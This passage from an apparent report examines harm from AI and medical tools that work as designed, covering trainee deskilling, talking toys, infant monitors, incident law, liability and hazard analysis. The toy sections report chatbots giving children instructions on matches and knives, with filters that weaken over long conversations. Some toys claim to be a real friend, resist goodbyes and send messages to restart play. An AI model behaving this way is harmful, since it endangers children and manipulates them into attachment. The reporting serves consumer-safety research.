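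Monnerat acknowledges in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that there is still no direct evidence that AI has caused never-skilling in clinical trainees. A maths lesson or a 35-minute coding task is a poor model of medical training, which lasts years and includes supervised work with patients. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how people once feared that calculators would ruin pupils' grasp of mathematics, but schools adapted successfully. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because calculator users still decide what to calculate, while AI increasingly also takes over interpretation and judgement.

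Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that medical schools might restrict AI until trainees reach basic competence, and then keep testing their skills. But a complete ban would deprive beginners of explanations and feedback, which they need more than experts do. Monnerat distinguishes programs that give a diagnosis from those that ask questions and comment on the trainee's reasoning.

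Supervisors can make some of this difference by asking trainees for their own diagnosis and evidence before the trainees consult the AI. A review in the New England Journal of Medicine, described in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, gives supervisors a framework for these conversations. A medical school could test whether diagnosing first protects trainees' skills by randomly assigning some trainees to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and letting others see it from the start. Some months later, the school would test both groups on new cases without AI.

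## Talking toys and infant monitors

AI toys are dolls, soft animals and small robots that hold conversations. A microphone picks up the child's voice, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes a reply, and the toy reads it aloud. The toy company adds instructions and filters to keep the replies suitable for children. The effects of these toys are harder to measure than those of the chatbot at the Turkish school, where an exam showed how it had affected pupils, because a three-year-old can't sit an exam.

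*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. Companies sell them for ages 3 to 12, although they use largely the same language models as chatbots for adults. The toys differ in when they listen. One requires the child to hold down a button. Another starts at a wake word and keeps recording for 10 seconds after the child stops talking. A third listens all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

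Some of the harms testers report occur when a toy does something its maker tried to prevent, such as explaining how to light a match, but others occur when it works as intended, such as by making a child want to keep talking.

### Unsafe answers

FoloToy's Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, is the best-known failure. In PIRG's 2025 tests, it told researchers where to find knives and matches and talked at length about sex. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* records that it also explained how to light the matches, and that FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review. In PIRG's latest tests, a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

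A conversation has no single right answer, so a talking toy doesn't have an error rate in the way a screening program does. But no plausible specification for a young child's teddy bear would allow it to explain how to light matches. FoloToy treated its bear's instructions for doing so as a fault and seems to have fixed it.

When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, GoLabs' AI Panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo's plastic bunny, which is marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first time. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short check before sale could easily miss the problem. In the clearest malfunction, Ropet's robotic pet photographed a researcher while in "Minor Mode", a setting that Ropet says stops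 the toy from taking new photos.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The researchers judged 27 per cent of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. One tester, posing as an eight-year-old who liked jumping from high places, asked Miko 3 where else to jump from. The toy suggested a roof or a window, among other places, and added a reminder to be safe. Another tester, using an account for a six-year-old, asked Bondu about "four twenty", and the toy correctly explained the slang term's origin in cannabis culture, which was unsuitable for a child of that age.

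Some of the tests deliberately raised sensitive subjects, so a family should not expect a rate of 27 per cent in ordinary play. Common Sense Media contrasts this figure with a poll in which only 4 per cent of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of families. A third of the parents also said they didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate, so the poll is weak evidence for either a high or a low rate.

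### Toys that work as companions

R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, considers failed filters fixable. In *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, she contrasts them with problems that arise when the technology "gets too good" and a toy promises to be a child's best friend. In PIRG's 2025 tests, two of the four toys sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving. One was apparently Miko 3, a robot for ages 5 to 10. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the robot was less likely to protest at the end of a conversation in the 2026 tests than before.

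Common Sense Media lists the features of AI toys that build attachment. The toys remember earlier conversations, often use the child's name, and express concern or excitement about what the child is doing. When a tester stopped answering Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. When a tester raised the possibility of overusing the toy, Bondu replied that it was "real as your friend". Miko 3 agreed to talk all night. Some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so parents may have to pay for more time with a toy their child regards as a friend.

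Miko advertises its robot as a companion, and all of these behaviors fit the specification of such a product. Common Sense Media says the companies designed them deliberately to increase use. The claim is most convincing for the messages to a child who has stopped playing, since someone had to build a toy that sends them. It is less certain for replies that resist a goodbye, because a language model might learn these from the human conversations in its training data without anyone intending it.

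In Common Sense Media's poll, 70 per cent of parents said it was extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22 per cent wanted it to be a companion, and 56 per cent said they did not. A toy can therefore work as its maker intended without doing what parents bought it for. If a company judged its toy by hours of use, it would count a child who could not put the toy down as a success, much as GPT Base would have looked successful if judged by practice scores.

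A child might come to prefer a toy that always agrees over friends who sometimes don't, and so get less practice at compromise. Talking to the toy may also replace building, drawing and playing with other children. A child who confides in a toy may not tell an adult, and what the child says goes to a company. Miko warned in a disclaimer, quoted by The National (2025), that it "may share some data" with outside game developers and advertising partners. Better speech recognition and stricter filters would remove none of these dangers and might increase some, because a child is more likely to confide in a toy that responds sensibly.

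These tests show what the toys say, but the testers were adults, so they can't show how children respond.

### What fourteen children did with Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge watched children play with one of these toys, Curio's soft toy Gabbo, in spring 2025 and published their report in March 2026. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project, which they carried out in disadvantaged areas. They surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child, who drew pictures during the conversation, and a parent. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the play sessions, gives the children's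 ages as three to five.

Gabbo often failed to follow what was going on. It talked over children, mistook parents' voices for the child's, and sometimes didn't react when a child mentioned feelings. Several children became visibly frustrated. When a three-year-old said, "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When a five-year-old said, "I love you", it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided."

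The children still hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre stresses that this may only reflect their vivid imaginations, and children say such things to ordinary teddy bears too. She is concerned that a child may tell the toy about a worry instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either. The report recommends limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, and safety labels that parents can recognise.

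The researchers kept the study small so that they could observe play in detail. It gives good evidence that Gabbo was bad at pretend play and at playing with several people. The study had no comparison group playing with an ordinary toy and did not follow the children's development, so it cannot show that Gabbo harmed them.

Gabbo's reply to "I love you" was cold and confusing, but repairing it may not be enough. When a Common Sense Media tester said the same thing to Miko 3, it answered that their chats made it "so happy". The tester asked whether it enjoyed talking as much as the tester did, and the toy claimed to like the tester even more. Miko 3's answer was fluent and warm, yet critics objected to it too. A company that fixed Gabbo by making it sound more like Miko 3 would have replaced a malfunction with the kind of attachment that the Cambridge researchers want to limit. To write an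 answer that avoids both problems, a company has to decide what the toy is for. Such an answer might thank the child, mention that it is only a toy and suggest a hug from a parent.

### Whether Gabbo malfunctioned

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports about harm from AI. In its summary, OECD's *AI-Powered Toys Cause Emotional Harm to Young Children Due to Misinterpretation* says that "malfunctions" in the Cambridge study led to confusion and anxiety. But it classifies the case as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, and explains that the article reported no actual harm. That explanation fits the study better than the summary does.

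Some of Gabbo's behaviour was a malfunction. Mishearing "I'm sad" is an ordinary speech-recognition error, and a toy that makes many such errors does not work as a conversational toy. The reminder about guidelines is harder to classify, because it looks like a safety rule that triggered as programmed but at the wrong moment. The remark about the present was literally true. Gabbo may have been doing all that its software allowed, in which case the fault lies in selling it as a playmate for children who play by pretending. The children's affection for the toy was not a malfunction, since a companion toy is meant to produce it.

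The monitor classifies other toy reports differently. OECD's *AI Toys for Children Found to Cause Harmful and Inappropriate Interactions* classes the Common Sense Media findings, including emotional manipulation, as an incident in which harm occurred, and does not call them a malfunction. In OECD's *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content*, the label for PIRG's 2025 findings depends on which news article the software processed. The software classed one television station's story of 14 November 2025 as an incident and another station's story from the same day as a hazard.

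### Lasting effects and possible benefits

Researchers know almost nothing about how these toys affect children over time. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases, found 346 results and kept seven studies of AI toys for children aged five and under. Those studies covered teaching children about AI, designing toys and how people used them, but offered little or no evidence about education, development, mental health or privacy. All seven date from 2019 to 2022, before language models became common in toys. Cross told Daily Voice that some long-term effects will remain unknown until the first children raised with AI companions grow up.

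Evidence for the benefits is also lacking. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could help children learn to communicate. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that the early years staff consulted feared unknown effects but thought the toys might help with language. Common Sense Media, which advises against the toys for children aged five and under, accepts that they can make up stories around a child's own ideas, handle simple requests for a joke or a song, and encourage a curious child to ask questions. Nearly a quarter of the parents in its poll said they were likely to use an AI toy in place of screen time. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the toy, since some direct children to videos and apps.

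Miko argues that its robot is educational and built for children, with parental control "at its core". The company told Giella that the robot does better than leading general-purpose AI models on Miko's own child-safety tests, and that PIRG's 2026 report named Miko as having the most consistent safeguards. Parents can also switch off the chatbot. These are real improvements in what the toy says, but Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, objects that AI toys take the place of human relationships and offline play, which would apply even to a toy that never gave an unsafe answer. According to Fairplay, Amazon removed toys by Miko, Curio and six other brands from its site in early December 2026. California and New York have passed temporary bans on some AI toys.

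Researchers could separate the effect of companionship from that of conversation by giving some families a toy that calls itself a friend, and others the same toy without memory, declarations of affection or attempts to prolong play. A third group would get an ordinary soft toy. Until such a trial is run, harm to children's relationships is plausible but not shown. The Cambridge researchers advise parents who buy an AI toy to keep it in a shared room, play alongside the child and talk about what it says.

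### Monitors that read a baby's pulse and oxygen

Researchers can compare the readings from wearable infant monitors with those from a hospital instrument. The American company Owlet makes the best-known monitor, a sock that shines red and infrared light into the baby's foot during sleep. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light and more infrared than oxygen-poor blood, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption indicates the oxygen level. The sensor uses the part of the signal that rises and falls with each heartbeat, which also gives the pulse. If a reading crosses a limit, a base station or the parents' phone sounds an alarm.

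An infant oxygen monitor can work without machine learning. A formula based on earlier measurements converts the light ratio into an oxygen level, and a fixed rule triggers the alert. Owlet's original Smart Sock sounded an alarm if oxygen fell below 80 per cent. Companies may add machine learning to filter out kicking or to estimate how well the baby slept, but outsiders often can't tell whether they have. Camera monitors such as Nanit and CuboAi use machine learning to follow breathing movements or detect a covered face, but they do not measure oxygen. Talking toys depend on machine learning to recognise speech and to answer.

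Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors*, compared two wearable monitors with a hospital oximeter on 30 babies in an American children's hospital. Owlet's Smart Sock 2 detected low oxygen with a sensitivity of 89 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent, but it performed inconsistently. The company has since replaced that model. Baby Vida never detected low oxygen and sometimes showed a falsely low pulse.

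In October 2021 the FDA warned Owlet that it was selling the Smart Sock as a medical device without authorisation, and the company stopped selling it in the United States. The agency authorised a successor, the Dream Sock, in November 2023. Parents of healthy babies aged 1 to 18 months can buy it without a prescription. It shows the baby's pulse and oxygen level and sends alerts. The authorisation covers these functions and does not mean that the sock prevents deaths. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in its 2022 guidance on safe sleep, told parents not to use home heart and breathing monitors to reduce the risk of sudden infant death, because there is no evidence that they do. The Academy also worries that parents who trust a monitor will take less care over precautions that work, such as laying the baby on its back.

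### Correct alarms from healthy babies

Healthy babies often have readings that look alarming. The Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation, an American study published in 2001, recorded the breathing and heartbeat of 1,079 babies at home for a total of more than 700,000 hours. Of these babies, 41 per cent had at least one pause in breathing or slowing of the heart that crossed the usual alarm limits. Such events were common even in healthy babies born at term. A sleeping baby's blood oxygen can also dip for a few seconds when breathing pauses, then recover without help.

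Suppose that 1,000 babies who seem healthy wear a perfectly accurate monitor for six months. In 100 of them, blood oxygen briefly falls below the alarm limit and recovers. Two others have an infection or a heart problem that their parents have not noticed. The monitor correctly raises an alarm for all 102, but only 2 per cent of them need treatment. A lower limit or a longer delay before the alarm sounds would reduce the alarms from healthy babies, but could also postpone the alarm for the two who are ill.

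A monitor alarm at night may send a family to the emergency department, where the baby looks well and has a normal oximeter reading. The doctor may still order blood tests or a chest X-ray, or keep the baby overnight. If the hospital's monitor then records another brief dip in oxygen, the parents may go home believing that their child has a breathing disorder. This resembles overdiagnosis in cancer screening, because the finding is real but would never have hurt the baby. The evidence comes mainly from doctors' accounts and from what researchers know about healthy babies' readings, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

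Many parents say the monitors help them. In 2017, Owlet's own researchers reported, using data from more than 47,000 newborns, that well over 90 per cent of parents who answered a survey felt less anxious and slept better. These parents had chosen to buy the product, and there was no comparison group. Still, sleep matters to exhausted parents, and an alert could sometimes reveal a dangerous heart rhythm before anyone noticed symptoms.

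### What the doctor has to decide

If a doctor sends the baby home after an alarm, they might miss a rare serious illness, but if they order tests for every such baby, they will mostly be testing healthy ones, some of whom will have misleading results that lead to further tests. The doctor cannot tell from the number on the parents' phone whether the baby is ill, because a loose sock, a harmless dip and an early infection can all produce the same reading.

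The American Academy of Pediatrics published guidance in 2016 on a related problem, episodes in which an adult sees a baby turn blue or pale, stop breathing, go limp or stop responding, and the baby then recovers. For low-risk babies, it advises against routine blood tests and chest X-rays, and against admission solely for monitoring. To count as low-risk, a baby must be more than 60 days old, must not have been born very early, and must have had only one episode, lasting less than a minute, with nothing worrying in the history or examination. An alarm alone does not count as an episode under the guidance, because nobody saw anything wrong with the baby. It would be odd to do more tests on that baby than on one whose parents saw it turn blue.

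The doctor therefore has to find out what the parents saw when they reached the cot. The baby's colour, breathing and responsiveness, and any fever, poor feeding or premature birth, matter more than the recorded number. If the baby is well and a short check with a hospital oximeter is normal, it is usually reasonable to reassure the parents. A baby who is very young or premature, or who looked blue, needs more than a short check and reassurance.

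The parents will also ask whether to put the sock back on that night. If they do, another alarm is likely, and they need to know beforehand to look at the baby first and to call an ambulance if the baby is blue, limp or struggling to breathe. If they leave the sock off, they may lie awake listening.

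## How law and incident reporting treat harm without a fault

If a monitor correctly detects a harmless dip in a baby's oxygen level and a hospital then does needless blood tests, the manufacturer may not have to report an incident. Some legal definitions of an incident cover harm from any use of a system, while others require a fault in the system.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definition appears in *Name it to tame it*, an article on its AI policy site. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires companies to report "serious incidents", a term the European Commission tries to explain in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The EU and the United States also have separate reporting rules for medical devices.

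| Definition | Operative words | Does it cover harm from a system that works correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | "development, use or malfunction" | Yes |
| EU AI Act | "incident or malfunctioning" | Doubtful, because the Act does not define "incident" |
| EU medical device rules | "any undesirable side-effect" | Yes, for side-effects on the body |
| US medical device rules | "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, or a malfunction | Only for deaths and serious injuries |

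The OECD's definition is the widest. Its word "use" covers the case in Durham, where a correct alert outed a pupil to an unsupportive family. The definition also includes a "series of events", so it can cover harm that builds up slowly. But it doesn't require anyone to report anything, because the OECD wrote it to help governments describe and compare cases.

Under the AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if somebody has died. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned "deviation in the characteristics of performance". A system malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls short of the performance its provider stated. Under these definitions, the 65 additional cancer diagnoses in the MASAI trial would not be an incident even if all of them were unnecessary, because the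 system performed as expected.

However, the draft is inconsistent. Its examples of incidents include "misclassifications", with no exception for errors within the provider's stated error rate. Taken literally, this would make an expected false alarm reportable if it led to serious harm. Another example is a recruitment tool that rejects qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. Such a tool might do this by accurately reproducing past decisions. A hospital model that predicted cost instead of illness could count as the same kind of incident if it breached EU equality law on a large scale.

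For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a company reports physical harm under the device rules. EU guidance on those rules describes a side-effect as an unwanted medical effect on the body from normal use, without any malfunction. A rash under an infant monitor's sensor would qualify, but a needless operation after a correct scan fits less well because it results from a doctor's decision. Casus Consulting notes that the guidance lists "inappropriate treatment" among the indirect harms a device can cause, but the harm in the example given begins with imprecise readings from the device.

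If a manufacturer has documented a side-effect for users and stated how often it occurs, the manufacturer does not have to report each case, only a significant rise in frequency or severity. Sweden's medical products agency took a similar approach in 2018 to Natural Cycles, an app that uses body temperature to predict a woman's fertile days. A Stockholm hospital had found that 37 of 668 women seeking abortions over four months had relied on the app. The agency concluded that the number of unwanted pregnancies matched the failure rate the company had stated, and asked the company to explain the risk more clearly.

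In the United States, what a manufacturer must report depends on how bad the outcome is. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, explain that a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, even if the cause is poor design, unclear labelling or user error rather than a malfunction. If nobody has died or been seriously injured, the manufacturer has to report only malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. It could therefore have to report a patient's death after a correct but distracting alert, but not a thousand unnecessary blood tests.

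Many of the tools in schools and hospitals fall outside these rules. In 2016 the US Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that advises health professionals, provided the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Dropout scores, message monitoring and homework chatbots are not medical devices either.

### What the American reports contain

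David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues examined 266 reports to the FDA from 2015 to October 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. They sorted the reports by whether the main problem lay in the device or in how people used it. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes the study.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient was harmed |
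|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7). In one case, someone working from home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target of a patient's radiotherapy, and a later review did not catch the mistake.

The reporting rule probably exaggerates this difference. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that could injure somebody, even if nobody has been hurt, but must report a user's mistake only after a death or serious injury, so harmless mistakes seldom reach the database. The 93 per cent figure is also weak evidence about AI, because 184 of the reports concerned one model of mammography machine and mostly described mechanical faults, such as parts that moved unexpectedly. Algorithm errors were the main problem in only 25 reports.

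The reports closest to harm from a working tool concern a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms. It showed five people a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having heart attacks. The readings may have been right, since the heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack. One user delayed seeking help and later learned that an artery was completely blocked. The manufacturer, which had labeled the monitor as unable to detect heart attacks, blamed user error. The five people were using the monitor outside its intended purpose, but a company that sells heart monitors to the public can expect frightened people to use them this way.

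Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports, filed up to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63 per cent of them. Companies classified 91 per cent of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77 per cent for devices without AI. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both the person reporting it said the device was not to blame.

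### Why gradual harm goes unreported

An incident report begins when someone notices that a patient has been harmed and suspects the device. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the forecast may still have been sound, because one in five patients given that forecast should be healthy. If the tool gives the same forecast to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but nobody could tell that from any single result.

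Harm from an accurate tool can be just as hard to see. Suppose 200 hospitals each use a tool on 1,000 patients, and doctors' responses to it raise the number of deaths at each hospital from 10 to 11. The tool has contributed to 200 deaths, but nobody can tell which of the 11 patients at each hospital would have lived without it. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 160,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, so no hospital could find it in its own records.

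Injured people often don't know that they were harmed. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer believes that screening saved her life. The patients whom the cost model ranked too low may never have heard of the care programme. Patients whose doctors miss an adenoma because of deskilling may have no sign of it until cancer appears years later. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may also stop looking at a tool they find useless and not tell the manufacturer.

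Low numbers of reports are therefore weak evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2 per cent of the devices had reported adverse events and 5.8 per cent had been recalled. Both figures were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or their harms may be harder to recognise. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, add that the reports do not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them.

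Regular monitoring would catch some of what individual reports miss. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance that manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports on changes in a tool's training data, its patients and the places where it is used. Both measures would help reveal a tool that has become less accurate, but they might miss a harmful tool that stays accurate, such as the survival model whose AUC rose because patients who were denied radiotherapy died.

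### Duties before a product goes on sale

The AI Act does more to address harm from correctly working systems before sale than after it. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks of using it "in accordance with its intended purpose" and to consider foreseeable misuse. The heart monitor's maker would have to consider users with chest pain. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias. It does not require evidence that they resist the bias, which the mammography experiments suggest is harder than being aware of it.

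Another provision, Article 82, covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The authorities can require the company to remove the risk, but they have to learn of it first, and it may not appear in incident reports.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter,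 and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the rules that identify those systems apply.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the listed uses include AI that may determine a person's access to education or the course of their professional life, such as exam-scoring software. A homework chatbot that leaves pupils less able to do maths would probably fall outside them. AI in a toy can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component", but the 2026 regulation narrowed that term. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, explains that AI used only for purposes such as assistance or convenience no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because that test depends on failure, it does not fit a companion toy whose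 danger comes from holding a child's attention as its maker intended.

The Act also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that changes their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2025, and it applies even when the AI works correctly. It could cover a toy that repeatedly prompts a child to keep talking, but a regulator would need evidence of significant harm, and researchers have not yet produced any for AI toys.

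EU product safety law sets a broader standard. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a product is safe only if it presents no more than minimal, acceptable risks under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Its recitals mention risks to mental health from connected products, especially for children. Manufacturers must also report accidents in which using a product led to death or serious effects on health, even if the product was not faulty.

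Toys currently fall under their own directive, from 2009, which requires them not to endanger health or safety when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way. A new regulation explicitly adds children's mental health, but it applies only from August 2030. Manufacturers will then have to consider whether a talking bear that works well could harm a child psychologically, a question on which there is little evidence so far.

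American states have moved faster. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may apply to toys that remember a child. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. These duties address how well the product keeps people talking.

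Under the temporary bans on some AI toys in California and New York, the state does not have to show that any one toy is faulty. State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's bill in January 2026, proposing a four-year pause to give regulators time to write safety rules. A ban prevents harm that nobody can yet measure, but it also removes toys that might have helped children learn to talk.

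### When a working product is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, what its intended users need, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. A product can therefore meet its specification and still be defective. For example, a court might find a screening program defective because its display led radiologists to overlook areas it had not marked. But a product is not defective merely because a better one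 exists, so a better second version of a sepsis model doesn't make the first defective.

The court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. This makes a claim easier to prove, but it does not help someone harmed by a system that worked correctly. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, a company that ignored automation bias may face this second presumption even if its software was as accurate as the company promised.

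The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some losses of property and data. It does not cover a child's fondness for a toy, a lower exam mark or discrimination alone. Patients whom a cost model ranked too low would therefore need to show that missing out on care had injured them.

Causation is the greatest obstacle to claims for statistical harm. In the 200-hospital example, the tool caused one death in every 11, so the chance that it caused any particular death is about 9 per cent. A court that asks whether the tool more likely than not caused the death would reject all 2,200 claims, although 200 of them would be justified. The same problem arises in the radiotherapy example, although the harm was much greater. Of the 400 patients with fast-growing tumours who died under the new rule, 100 (25 per cent) would have survived with treatment.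 The directive allows courts to presume a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that the link is likely. Some legal systems, including France's, compensate patients for the loss of a chance of recovery, which suits such cases better.

### The doctor who follows or overrides an accurate tool

Courts usually judge a doctor's negligence by what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. A doctor who follows accurate software and gives standard treatment will therefore seldom be liable, even if the patient ends up worse off. For example, a surgeon who removes an overdiagnosed cancer has acted on a correct diagnosis, as other surgeons would. The patient has been injured but probably has no claim against the surgeon, and would struggle to prove one against the software's manufacturer.

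Overriding an accurate tool may be riskier for a doctor than following it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

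In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had not used AI, 73 per cent if an AI had found the bleed, and 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, 79 per cent sided with the patient if the AI had found the tumour and 64 per cent if it had not.

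These participants read short descriptions online, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, so the percentages are a poor guide to verdicts. The difference between the versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random. It suggests that a record of a correct AI warning makes the same mistake by a radiologist look worse.

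If a radiologist does not recall a woman with a high risk score and she later turns out to have had cancer, her lawyer can point to the score. A woman who has needless tests or treatment after a recall has no such record to use, since both the AI and the radiologist's decision to follow it will look reasonable. Fear of lawsuits could lead radiologists to recall more women, which could increase false alarms and overdiagnosis, though neither experiment measured how doctors behave.

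Information about the tool's errors may reduce this pressure. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer of them blamed the radiologist for disagreeing with it about the brain bleed. A hospital that tracks its own false alarms and keeps the brief notes on disagreements that Pesapane recommends would be better able to show a court why a radiologist overruled a warning.

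## Hazard analysis and safety cases for systems that do not fail

The EU's AI Act will require companies to identify the risks of using a high-risk system as intended, but it does not prescribe a method for finding them. Engineers call this search hazard analysis. With older methods, they look for parts that might break, so they tend to overlook harm from tools that work correctly. With newer methods, they look for unsafe behaviour whatever its cause. A company or hospital can use the results to write a safety case, the argument that the system is acceptably safe.

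### Looking for failures

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list a system's components and ask how each could fail, how likely that is and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident, work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combine the probabilities. Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that these calculations are sound only if each component behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, without feedback from the others.

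Polyp detection breaks that condition. Suppose doctors working alone overlook 25 per cent of the adenomas that the camera shows, and the software fails to mark 10 per cent. If doctors accept every correct mark, an adenoma goes undetected only when both miss it. An engineer who treats the two misses as independent multiplies 0.25 by 0.10 and expects 25 missed adenomas in every 1,000. But doctors who wait for the software's boxes may search less carefully. If they overlook half of the adenomas that the software does not mark, 50 in every 1,000 are missed, twice the prediction.

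Even 50 is far better than the 250 that doctors would miss without the software. But on a day when the software is off, the same habit might lead them to miss 300. The fault tree would still give 250, because the engineer measured the doctors' error rate before the software arrived. An engineer who suspected the problem could correct the tree, but the method doesn't prompt anyone to look for it.

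A search for failures also overlooks flawed requirements, like those given to the programmers at the English chemical plant. Such flaws matter even in aviation, where engineers are very good at building what the specification requires. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute every accident of a modern aircraft to mistakes in deciding whether the safety requirements dealt with every hazard, and none to a failure to check the finished system against those requirements. Their examples include the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a sensor failed and the requirements had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

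### The car industry's standard for insufficient functions

Carmakers have a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) applies to driver assistance and self-driving functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings. It covers what it calls functional insufficiencies and leaves faults to ISO 26262. The specification may be inadequate, so that the car does the wrong thing by design, or a working component may not perform well enough, as when a camera cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse.

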